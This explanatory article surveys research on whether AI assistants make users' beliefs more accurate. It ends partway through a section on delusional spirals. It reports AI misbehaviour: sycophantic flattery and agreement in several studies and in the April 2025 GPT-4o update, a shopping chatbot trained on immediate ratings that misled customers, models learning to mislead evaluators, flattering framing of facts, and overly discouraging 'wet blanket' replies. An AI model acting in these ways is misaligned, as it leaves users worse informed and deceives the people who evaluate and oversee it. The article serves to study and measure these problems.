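# The effect of AI assistants on the accuracy of users' beliefs

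## Why user approval and accurate beliefs can come apart

An AI assistant is a chat system that runs on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from huge quantities of existing text. People ask assistants for facts, advice and help with tasks, and they often leave the conversation with new beliefs, or with more or less confidence in old ones. The companies that build assistants count thumbs-up clicks, track how much people use the product and show users two answers side by side to see which they pick. These methods measure users' approval, which is different from whether their beliefs became more accurate. Changes in accuracy are harder to observe, because an observer has to know what the user thought before, what they think now and what the right answer is.

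The two facts can combine in four ways:

| | Better informed | Worse informed |
|---|---|---|
| **Pleased** | A cook asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, gets a correct answer and is glad to know. | A job applicant asks about a weak cover letter, reads that it is excellent and sends it off believing so. |
| **Displeased** | A tenant who felt sure of getting the whole deposit back learns that the lease allows a deduction for the broken window. | A beginner with a sensible running plan gets a discouraging lecture and wrongly concludes that the plan is hopeless. |

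The cook and the applicant both click thumbs-up, so their satisfaction scores are the same. An answer that annoys people may not inform them either, as the runner's case illustrates. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, evaluated Claude Sonnet 5 in 2026 and found much less flattery and undue agreement than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, its name for answers that are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

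Measuring whether someone is better informed requires a finer scale than right and wrong. A credence is how likely a person thinks a claim is to be true, as a number from 0 to 1. The tenant, for example, might have begun with a credence of 0.95 in a full refund and ended at 0.1. Bayes' rule gives the credence a person should hold after new evidence. Their new odds should be their earlier odds multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Someone with a credence of 0.5 (odds of 1 to 1) who hears "yes" from a source that confirms 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones should move to odds of 4 to 1, a credence of 0.8.

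### How ratings become a training signal

After its initial training, a language model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then apply preference training, which adjusts the model towards answers that get higher ratings from people or from a model that imitates human raters. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps.

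First, people read two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they like better. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give answers numerical scores that predict these choices. They commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the predicted chance that a person picks answer A over answer B is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is A's score minus B's. Finally, the assistant writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. A penalty limits how far the assistant moves from its starting version.

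Training on raters' judgments favors true answers only to the extent that raters recognize and reward them. Developers also use other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, safety and conformity with the company's own written rules alongside whether users like the answer. How developers balance these signals affects how the assistant behaves.

Training can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a much stronger tendency in the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how. In the idealised case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e raised to the power β times its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A higher β means that training pushes harder towards reward. Suppose a user holds a false belief, the untrained model agrees with it half the time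 and corrects it half the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the agreeing answer a reward about 0.41 higher than the correcting one. With β at 1, the trained model agrees 60% of the time, which matches the raters' preference. With β at 5, it agrees 88% of the time.

By the same arithmetic, raters who favour correction by 60 to 40 would produce a model that corrects 88% of the time. Shapira and colleagues' general result is that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour correlates positively with the exponential weight across the starting model's answers. If the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, training has little agreement to amplify. Under strong optimisation pressure, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can make agreement more common even when correction has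 the higher average reward, so checking the average reward is not enough.

### What a rating at the end of a chat records

People usually consult an assistant because they don't know the answer, so they can't easily judge the one they get. They also rate it before they know how things will turn out. A shopper rates the advice before the television arrives, and a patient rates the explanation before seeing the doctor. The rating therefore depends partly on how well they expect things to go, and that expectation comes largely from the assistant's answer. As a result, an answer that gives them false hope also gets a higher rating.

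Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, showed this with a shopping chatbot. They trained one version on feedback given right after the conversation and another on feedback given after a simulated outcome. A language model played the customers during training, but the final test used 200 people recruited online. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

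The chatbot trained on immediate feedback had an average rating of 3.74 at the end of the chat and 2.65 once the outcome was known. The other chatbot's averages were 3.69 and 3.71. A developer who saw only the end-of-chat ratings could not have told which chatbot was misleading its customers.

That comparison is fair because Liang and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of the two chatbots. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, such as how fussy people are or how much they know about televisions, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the chatbot. To find out whether an assistant helps at all, researchers also need a control group that goes without it or uses an ordinary alternative, such as a web search. This experiment had no such group, so its results can show how the two chatbots compare but not whether either was better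 than shopping alone.

To judge the size of a difference between two groups, readers need to know how much individual scores vary. The standard deviation measures their spread around the average, and dividing the difference by it gives an effect size comparable across scales. In the shopping experiment, the immediate ratings of the two chatbots differed by about 0.05 standard deviations. The ratings after the outcome differed by about 0.8, in favour of the chatbot that had scored slightly lower at first.

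This was a narrow task, with small models and ready-made replies, and even the second rating did not measure users' beliefs. But the problem also occurs outside shopping. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that evaluators with three to ten minutes per answer approved more wrong answers from a model after its preference training than before.

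### Sycophancy and where it comes from

Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating a user more than the evidence warrants, so confirming a correct claim is not sycophantic. Sycophancy also differs from ordinary error because the answer changes with what the user seems to want. An assistant that lacks the facts will get a question wrong whoever asks it.

Researchers can test for that difference by keeping the question fixed and changing only what the user reveals about their own view. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) did this with five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five praised a poem, argument or mathematical solution more when the user claimed to like it. When a user suggested a wrong answer, even adding "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%. After a user objected to a correct answer, Claude 1.3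 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants could name the author of a famous poem when asked, yet often went along with a user who credited it to someone else. These models are long out of date, and the results now matter mainly as a starting point for finding the cause.

Sharma and colleagues looked for that cause in 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic preference dataset. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of that choice. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

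The researchers also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the sycophantic answers, because the researchers had picked the best of 4,096 attempts and the bare corrections gave no reasons. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

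This evidence doesn't show that preference training is the only cause of sycophancy. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. When the researchers instead used the reward model to pick the best of several answers that had already been generated, two kinds of sycophancy decreased. They concluded that human preferences drive sycophancy "in part".

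Later work has narrowed the claim further. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers in three preference datasets, including the Anthropic collection used in the 2023 study, and took into account whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The share of comparisons won by the more agreeable answer exceeded the share won by the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and the preference for agreeable answers was often strongest where the user was right.

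However, when users made invalid claims about morality or their dealings with other people, the lean towards agreement reached 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while Community Alignment showed a slight lean the other way. The results seem to depend a good deal on who the raters are and what the researchers ask them to judge.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited the choices without training a model on them, but a small lean in the data could grow during training through the amplification that Shapira and colleagues describe. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that rating criteria and personalisation can push models towards agreement. Many developers now have a language model do part of the rating, following written criteria. One model-written set of criteria for "supportiveness" rewarded answers that "validate their views", and training on similar criteria made a small model somewhat more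 sycophantic. Personalisation had a larger effect. Placing a short profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by about seven percentage points on average.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user approval misleading a developer is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, released on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, by OpenAI's count. The company said the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive acts and reinforced negative emotions. On Sunday 27 April it changed the standing instructions that the model receives before every chat. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

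The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an added reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI added that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. In its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account separates the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes, so the common claim that the thumbs-up button caused the whole episode goes further than the evidence.

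OpenAI's release tests did not catch the model's sycophancy, and none of them measured it. The model generally did well on the company's standard evaluation questions. A small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product in live use, and they seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company relied on the favourable test results and launched it, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test was especially ill suited to detecting sycophancy because it relied on clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, and flattery can raise all of these.

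OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems block a launch. It also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should catch advice that users come to regret, but it still measures approval, and users who never discover an error in the advice stay satisfied.

User preferences also influence developers more directly. Anthropic tested its 2025 models by giving each one older conversations in which an earlier Claude might have been sycophantic and checking whether the new model changed course. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so appropriately 37% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 did so 10% of the time. Anthropic attributed the difference to Haiku's training, which had emphasised pushback. The company reduced pushback in Opus after testers found that it could feel excessive.

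## Defining an improvement in a user's beliefs

A researcher has to measure users' beliefs to find out whether users who get less pushback end up knowing more or less. The testers' complaint about pushback in Claude Opus 4.5 isn't evidence either way. One such measure is belief gain, which is how much higher a user's accuracy score is after a conversation than it would have been without it.

The researcher chooses claims that the conversation might affect, then establishes the ground truth, meaning which claims are true, using evidence that doesn't come from the assistant. Users state their credence in each claim before and after the conversation, and a formula converts each credence into a penalty, or loss, that grows with its distance from the truth. A control group states its credences at the same two times but doesn't have the conversation. The belief gain is the reduction in the users'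 loss minus the reduction in the control group's.

The most familiar formula is the Brier score, which squares the distance between the credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. A perfect credence has a loss of 0, and certainty in a falsehood has a loss of 1. Suppose a driver asks an assistant about a safety recall:

| Claim | Credence before | Credence after | Loss before | Loss after |
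|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The recall covers my car" (true) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| "I can safely drive it until the repair" (false) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Average | | | 0.205 | 0.265 |

The driver is now more confident in both claims and, on average, worse off by 0.06. Suppose similar drivers in the control group improve by 0.02 over the same period, perhaps because the questions prompt some of them to reread the manufacturer's letter. The belief gain is then −0.06 − 0.02 = −0.08. Nobody can observe the same driver both with and without the conversation, so in practice a belief gain is an average over a group.

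Real users can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people had short chats with assistants that argued for true or false answers. The researchers chose questions so that participants began with 50% of them right. After the final conversations, participants were 76% confident on average, and 47% of their answers were right. Someone who was 76% confident in every answer and got 47% right would have an average Brier loss of about 0.33, compared with 0.25 for someone who said 50% every time.

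Researchers sometimes leave out the control group. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) did so because earlier studies of the same kind had found that beliefs barely changed among people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated. That is reasonable for beliefs about old conspiracy theories, but risky for the driver, who might change their belief by reading the letter at home. The choice of control also determines what the belief gain measures. If the control group searches the web, the gain shows whether the assistant improves beliefs more than searching does.

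### Why the formula squares the error

A simpler formula would average the plain distances from the truth. The driver's errors would go from 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.2 and 0.7. Their average would be 0.45 both before and after the conversation, so the conversation would appear to have done no harm.

Measuring error by plain distance rewards exaggeration. Someone who privately thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true and reports the number r expects a loss of 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r, which simplifies to 0.7 − 0.4r. The loss falls as r rises, so the best report is 1. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives an odder example. An urn holds a red, a green and a blue ball, and someone draws one at random. A person with a credence of one third in each colour has a total error of 4/3. A person who absurdly gives all three colours a credence of 0 has a total error of only 1, whichever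 ball is drawn.

The Brier score doesn't have this fault. If a person's real credence is p and they report r, their expected loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report. The second is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so the honest report has the lowest expected loss. Rounding 0.7 up to 1 adds 0.09 to the expected loss. Statisticians call a formula with this property a strictly proper scoring rule, which Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define as one that gives the honest forecast a better expected score than any other. They treat higher scores as better, but most of the recent literature treats lower scores as better, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). Lower is also better for the Brier loss used here.

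The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its loss is −ln r if the claim is true and −ln(1 − r) if it is false, where ln is the natural logarithm. The expected loss, −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r), is again lowest at r = p. The driver's average loss rises from about 0.60 to 0.71, so the conversation did harm by both scores.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how they treat extreme confidence. A credence of 0.99 in a false claim has a Brier loss of 0.98 and a logarithmic loss of 4.6. At 0.9999, the Brier loss is barely higher, but the logarithmic loss doubles to 9.2, and at 1 it is infinite. A single participant who answers "100%" for a false claim would therefore make the whole study's average logarithmic loss infinite, so researchers who use this score have to cap the answers, for instance at 1% and 99%.

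Levinstein offers a practical way to choose between the two. Suppose someone offers the driver a bet that pays $2 if a claim is true, at a random price between nothing and $2. The driver buys whenever the price is below what they think the bet is worth. They will sometimes turn down a good bet on a true claim or buy a worthless bet on a false one. The average cost of these mistakes, in dollars, is exactly the Brier loss. The false belief about driving the car would have cost 25 cents per bet on average before the conversation and 49 cents after it.

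The Brier score gives every level of confidence the same importance, because the random price represents ignorance about which decisions a person will face. The logarithmic score gives more importance to decisions that depend on probabilities near 0 or 1. Levinstein gives the example of fire insurance, where a homeowner with a 1% chance of losing the house needs a very different policy from one with a 0.01% chance. The Brier score is a sensible default because researchers rarely know what users will do with their beliefs.

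### True sentences and inaccurate beliefs

Checking an assistant's sentences against reference works is easier than questioning its users twice, but it measures the accuracy of the sentences rather than of the users' beliefs. An assistant might truthfully tell the driver that the recall is precautionary, that nobody has reported an injury and that the repair takes an hour. If the manufacturer has also told owners to stop driving the car, and the assistant leaves that out, the driver will come away with the false belief that the car is safe to drive, even though a fact-checker would find no errors in what the assistant said.

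Omission is only one way this can happen, and it may not be the most common. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) built 160 scenarios in which someone faces a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, and supplied six facts for each, half of them favourable. Twelve model configurations wrote a neutral summary of each set of facts and then another on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to sign up.

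The goal hardly changed which facts the models included. At worst, the tilt was equivalent to leaving out one unfavourable fact in about every eleven summaries. But the models tended to put favourable facts earlier. In the model with the largest shift, the chance that a favourable fact came before an unfavourable one rose by about 17 percentage points. All the models also described the same facts in more flattering language, as when a maximum cost of $8,900 becomes "just $8,900". The experiment graded texts and had no human readers, so it can't show how much these changes would affect anyone's beliefs.

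Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue for a conspiracy theory that each participant was unsure about, using only accurate and truthful arguments. Belief in the theory rose by 4.55 points on a 100-point scale, although about nine in ten of the theories were false. An automated fact-check rated 5.9% of the model's main factual claims as plainly false, so true statements may not account for the whole rise. Without the instruction to be accurate, the rise was 11.9 points. Accurate statements evidently help a great deal, but they don't guarantee accurate beliefs.

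Users can also misread an answer that contains the right information. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that language models tend to mix affirmation into their corrections of users' factual mistakes, which makes the corrections easy to miss. A grader who reads the whole answer carefully will find the correction and pass the answer, but a user who skims everything after the friendly opening may miss it. Asking users afterwards what they believe catches this problem, whether it comes from how the answer was written or how it was read.

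### Which claims to score

The driver's conversation counts as harmful when the two claims have equal weight, because the driver's belief about the true claim (the recall's coverage) improved by 0.12 while their belief about the false one (the car's safety) worsened by 0.24. If the coverage claim had more than two thirds of the weight, the conversation would count as an improvement. In this case the safety claim should have more weight, since a mistake about it could kill someone. But a researcher who chooses the weights after seeing the results can often get the answer they want.

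Equal weighting also gives too much credit for trivia. An assistant could teach a user a hundred facts about the history of the car's manufacturer, and these would outweigh the one error that matters. Philosophers have many examples of truths not worth having, such as Levinstein's example of whether the Sahara holds an odd number of grains of sand. Levinstein's remedy, which follows from the betting argument, is to weight each claim in proportion to how likely the person is to act on it and how much is at stake when they do.

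Those stakes must not depend on whether the claim is true. If "this lump is cancerous" counted nine times as much when true as when false, a patient with a credence of 0.1 would get the best expected Brier score by reporting 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a general proof of this by Levinstein, and the difficulty it creates, because the importance of many facts does depend on how life goes. Facts about a person's well-being, for example, matter far more to someone who has fallen in love with them. In practice, experimenters can fix one weight per claim in advance.

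The wording of the claims also matters, because the Brier score gives no credit for near misses. In an example by the philosopher Graham Oddie, the flag of Suriname has one star. One person is certain that it has two, and another is split evenly between two and three. The first person seems closer to the truth, but on the claims "one star", "two stars" and "three stars", their total loss is 2 and the other person's is 1.5. If the researcher instead asks about "more than one star" and "more than two stars", the totals are 1 and 1.25, so the first person scores better. For dates, prices and doses, it is therefore better to ask about thresholds or to ask for the number itself.

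A conversation may also affect beliefs that never come up in it. When Costello and colleagues' model talked people into or out of one conspiracy theory, their belief in other theories moved the same way. To capture such changes, a list of claims should include some related claims as well as those the assistant wrote about.

### Questions without an agreed answer

All of this assumes that somebody knows the truth. *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology* (2012), which discusses how to judge social practices by the true beliefs they produce, points out that often nobody does.

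Where experts disagree about an answer, researchers can instead test whether users understand the disagreement. Economists may dispute whether a particular rise in the minimum wage will cost jobs, but questions about whether they disagree and what each side's main evidence is still have correct answers. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) calls for AI systems that can explain why a debate exists and recognise when scientists have reached a firm consensus despite a noisy fringe. Researchers can test whether users can do the same.

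Another option is to score users against the credence that a panel of experts thinks the evidence supports. If the panel chooses 0.7, the loss is the squared difference between the user's credence and 0.7, so a user who moves from 0.95 to 0.75 has improved even if the claim later proves true. This is fair as long as the panel has read the evidence correctly, but otherwise the score only measures agreement with the panel.

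Researchers can score beliefs about facts for accuracy, but not judgments of value. The question "Should my mother move into a care home?" involves both. Beliefs about the fees, the waiting list and her risk of a fall can be scored, but there is no ground truth for how much independence she should give up for safety. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) compared beliefs before and after an AI's answer on fact-checking questions and on matters of opinion. On both, the researchers could measure how often people agreed with the AI and how strongly they held their views. They could count a change as a gain or a loss only on the fact-checking questions, because those had right and wrong answers.

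Some beliefs about oneself can be tested and others can't. A quiz can test someone's belief that they understand compound interest. No such test exists for "I am a talented writer", though "an editor would accept this story" is a similar claim that can be tested. Some beliefs about oneself also help make themselves true. A runner who wrongly concludes that a sensible training plan is hopeless may give it up and then fail to finish the race. The runner's pessimism would look accurate if it were scored against that result. Levinstein excludes such cases by assuming that a belief doesn't affect the event it concerns. In an experiment, researchers can ask about something the belief can't change, such as how many runners with similar times complete the plan.

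### Veritism and its critics

Belief gain applies the philosopher Alvin Goldman's veritism to a single conversation. Goldman developed veritism for society as a whole, to judge courts, newspapers, laboratories and other sources of belief by whether people end up believing what is true. In Goldman's *Social Epistemology* (1999), good practices are those that "on average, increase the truth-possession of their users". Raising a credence from 0.40 to 0.80 is a gain if the claim is true and a loss if it is false. Goldman rejects agreement as the goal because people can agree on something false, such as that the earth is flat.

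Goldman and the mathematician Moshe Shaked proved that people who know how reliable their evidence is, and who update by Bayes' rule, move towards the truth on average. The source in the earlier example of Bayes' rule was right 80% of the time. Someone who consults it with a credence of 0.5 ends with a credence in the truth of 0.8 four times out of five and 0.2 the rest of the time, an average of 0.68. Consulting the source is a good practice, even though it leaves one person in five worse informed. Similarly, an assistant can improve users' beliefs on average and still leave some users worse informed, so one user's bad experience doesn't show that the assistant is bad.

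Goldman's ranking also doesn't specify how much better one credence is than another. It implies that the driver's credence improved on one claim and worsened on the other, but comparing the size of the two changes requires a measure such as the Brier score.

Many philosophers think that veritism leaves out too much. Sosa (2021), in *On veritism. Pritchard's veritism*, imagines Big Brother brainwashing people into believing the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, every word of which is true. People would gain an enormous number of true beliefs, but Sosa denies that this would be wholly good, even for their knowledge. *Pritchard's Case for Veritism* (2021) similarly argues that a good inquirer values justified belief and knowledge for their own sake, as well as for the truths they lead to.

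Veritists can answer part of this. According to *Veritism and epistemic value*, Goldman replies that a true belief reached by a reliable method is worth more than a lucky one because it has greater value in future. Researchers can test for this future value by asking users new questions on the same subject, some of them weeks later. A driver who only memorised the assistant's verdict on one recall notice will do worse on the next than a driver who learned how to read such notices.

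The same test helps assess understanding, which is more than a collection of separate true beliefs. A teacher who describes gas molecules as points that never attract one another is saying something false, but the description helps the class predict how gases behave. A score based only on the literal statement would fall, while one that included the predictions could rise. But if people object to the brainwashing because of its method, no list of questions will capture that objection, and a separate measure of how users reach their beliefs is needed.

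Another objection is that a user's average accuracy can improve even as they acquire a dangerous false belief. Suppose an assistant reduces a user's loss by 0.02 on each of 99 claims about running a household, but raises their credence that bleach and an ammonia cleaner are safe to mix from 0.1 to 0.9, which increases the loss on that claim by 0.80. The average loss over all 100 claims still falls by about 0.012. The Brier score squares errors, so large ones count for more, but the loss on a single claim can never exceed 1, however harmful the error. Researchers can give more weight to claims they know are dangerous, but they won't foresee every danger, so a study should also report how often users ended up confident in something false, and what it was.

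A more accurate belief isn't always a benefit. Goldman (2009), in a second paper titled *Social Epistemology*, ranks being informed above being uninformed, and both above being misinformed, but lists cases where ignorance is better. For example, other people shouldn't know a person's medical records or bank PIN. Someone may also prefer not to receive a blackmailer's message, because a threat can't influence a person who never receives it. In these cases beliefs would become more accurate, but the change would be unwelcome, so what an assistant should tell people doesn't depend only on whether it would make their beliefs more accurate.

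### Situational disempowerment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, put inaccurate beliefs into a broader account of how an assistant can harm its users. They call the harm situational disempowerment. It has three parts, each a matter of degree:

1. the person has a false picture of reality;
2. the person makes value judgments that aren't authentically their own;
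3. the person acts in ways that don't fit their values.

A conversation is disempowering to the extent that it moves someone in any of these directions. The researchers' example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince them that the forest is scrubland when it is home to endangered species. It might pressure them into ranking economic needs above the environment without changing their factual beliefs. Or it might draft a public comment for them that fails to express what they think.

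Like veritism, the definition concerns what happens to people rather than what they can do. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars and uses GPS instead has lost a skill, but isn't disempowered, because they still know where they are. Similarly, relying on an assistant is disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, borrowed values or actions the person wouldn't endorse.

The first part of the definition is close to a negative belief gain, but the two can give different results because they use different baselines. Suppose the driver already thinks the car is safe, and the assistant agrees without adding to the driver's confidence. The conversation hasn't moved the driver away from the truth, so by the definition it isn't disempowering. But if drivers in the control group read the manufacturer's letter and learn of the danger, the belief gain is negative, because it accounts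 for the better information that the assistant displaced.

The researchers worked from transcripts of real conversations, which seldom show what a user believed beforehand or would have learned elsewhere, so they rated the potential for distortion on a scale from none to severe. They rated letting a mistaken statistic pass as mild, and confirming a delusion or inventing information as severe. These ratings mostly describe what the assistant said, and a user may not believe even a severe distortion. The researchers counted a distortion as actual only when the transcript contained some sign of it, such as a user acting on a false belief.

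The second and third parts cover the questions about values that a belief gain has to leave out. An assistant could teach the person in the forest example a great deal about endangered species, producing a positive belief gain, while pushing them towards priorities they don't share. Detecting that would require knowing what the person really values, which the researchers acknowledge a transcript usually doesn't show.

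## How an agreeable assistant can mislead a careful reasoner

An agreeable assistant can make users' beliefs less accurate even if the users reason well and their only mistake is about how the assistant chooses what to tell them. Working through this case before running an experiment helps a researcher decide which changes in belief to look for.

Suppose a gardener's roses are dying from either a fungus or lack of water. The gardener thinks the two causes are equally likely, suggests fungus to an assistant, and gets five replies, each with a new piece of evidence for fungus. An honest source would give supporting evidence 70% of the time if the gardener were right and 30% of the time if they were wrong. Each supporting reply from such a source would multiply the gardener's odds on fungus by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Five would raise the odds from even to about 69 to 1, a probability of 98.6%.

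The same five messages should have much less effect on a gardener who suspects the assistant of agreeing with everyone:

| What the user thinks the assistant does | Chance of support if the user is right | Chance of support if the user is wrong | Credence after five supporting messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports evidence honestly | 0.7 | 0.3 | 98.6% |
| Agrees regardless in half its messages | 0.85 | 0.65 | 79% |
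| Always agrees | 1 | 1 | 50% |

A user might also think the assistant is equally likely to be completely honest or to always agree. This user ends up only 54% confident. Five agreements in a row would be unusual from an honest source, so the user becomes 92% sure that the assistant is a flatterer.

Suppose many gardeners start with a credence of 50%, half of them suggest the wrong cause, and all of them trust an assistant that always agrees. Half end with a credence of 98.6% in the truth and half with 1.4%, so the average is still 50%. But their average Brier loss nearly doubles, from 0.25 to 0.49. A researcher who looked only at the average credence would conclude that the assistant had no effect.

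### Evidence drawn from the user's own hypothesis

Batista and Griffiths (2026) prove a more general version of this result in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. In their model, the assistant produces the evidence one would expect to see if the user's hypothesis were true, including the occasional piece that counts against it.

Each user has seen some initial evidence, d₀, and has a credence p(h | d₀) in each possible hypothesis h. The user tells the assistant one hypothesis, h\*, and the chance of naming any particular hypothesis equals the user's credence in it. The assistant then produces a piece of evidence d with probability p(d | h\*). The user believes that d came from the world and applies Bayes' rule:

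p(h | d₀, d) = p(d | h) p(h | d₀) / Σₖ p(d | k) p(k | d₀),

where the sum covers every hypothesis k. The average new credence is this fraction multiplied by the probability of each possible d, added up over all of them. Because the assistant draws d from whichever hypothesis the user named, the probability of d is Σₖ p(d | k) p(k | d₀), which is also the bottom of the fraction. The two cancel, leaving

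Σ_d p(d | h) p(h | d₀) = p(h | d₀).

The average credence is therefore the same after the message as before it. In the gardeners' case, one message moves half of them to a credence of 0.7 in fungus and half to 0.3, so the average is 0.5. If the roses had a fungus and the evidence came from the roses themselves, the average would rise to 0.58, in line with Goldman and Shaked's result.

Individual users fare differently from the average. As messages accumulate, a user who follows Bayes' rule becomes more confident in the hypothesis that best predicts them. If the evidence comes from the world, this is the true hypothesis, provided the user has considered it. But an agreeable assistant generates evidence from h\*, the hypothesis the user suggested, so each user becomes steadily surer of h\*, whether or not it is true.

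The average stays exactly the same only if users name hypotheses in proportion to their credences. If they always named the one they thought more likely, a group that began with 60% credence in the truth would become more confident in it and a group that began with 40% would become less confident, even though the assistant added no information.

### The number-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. They recruited 557 people online to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by 2". In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. Everyone saw 2-4-6 first,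 and the later sequences depended on which version of the assistant they had:

| How the assistant chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default chatbot, with no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

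The confirming and contradicting assistants used only sequences that obeyed the true rule. For someone who guessed "up by 2", the confirming assistant might offer 8-10-12 and the contradicting one 2-8-14. The sequence 2-8-14 contradicts that guess but still rises in equal steps, so a participant could replace one narrow rule with another. Random even numbers break many narrow rules at once, which may be why they helped most.

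The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery. The gap in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences could easily be due to chance. The gap between the default chatbot and random sequences is much clearer, at 23.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13 to 34), although Batista and Griffiths hadn't planned that comparison. Among participants who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with confirming sequences and fell by 15.8 with contradicting ones. Participants rated their confidence in whatever rule they held at the time, so part of the fall probably comes from people switching to a new guess that they trusted less.

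Batista and Griffiths also conclude that the default chatbot was statistically equivalent to the confirming one. For discovery rates, their test counted any difference below 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, and neither group's rate was that high. The default chatbot did badly, but the test provides little evidence of how closely the two match.

In the random-sequence group, 16.1% of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. If the people who dropped out were the ones who were stuck, the random group's results look better than they should. But this is unlikely to explain the main finding. Even if 16% of the random group also failed to state a final rule, and all of them would have got it wrong, the group's discovery rate would fall to about 25%, still four times the default chatbot's.

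It is harder to judge how far the result applies outside a number puzzle. Participants spent about five minutes on a task with little at stake, and the assistant was their only source of examples, whereas a gardener can also look at the roses or ask a neighbour. Batista and Griffiths note that political and social beliefs may be harder to shift because people hold them more firmly, but that chatbots may also be more agreeable on these subjects because developers train them to avoid giving offence.

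The experiment also does not show that the default chatbot was trying to please anyone, since 8-10-12 is a natural continuation of 2-4-6. A fifth version of the assistant, which praised participants enthusiastically but had no instructions about sequences, had a discovery rate of 11.8%, no worse than the default's. The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the flattery, so a sycophancy test that measures only praise could miss the problem.

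### Delusional spirals in a simulated user

Three rounds are too few to show what happens when a user's growing confidence affects what they say next. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations of 100 rounds. They wanted to explain reports of people who, after long exchanges with a chatbot, became certain of outlandish things, such as having made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

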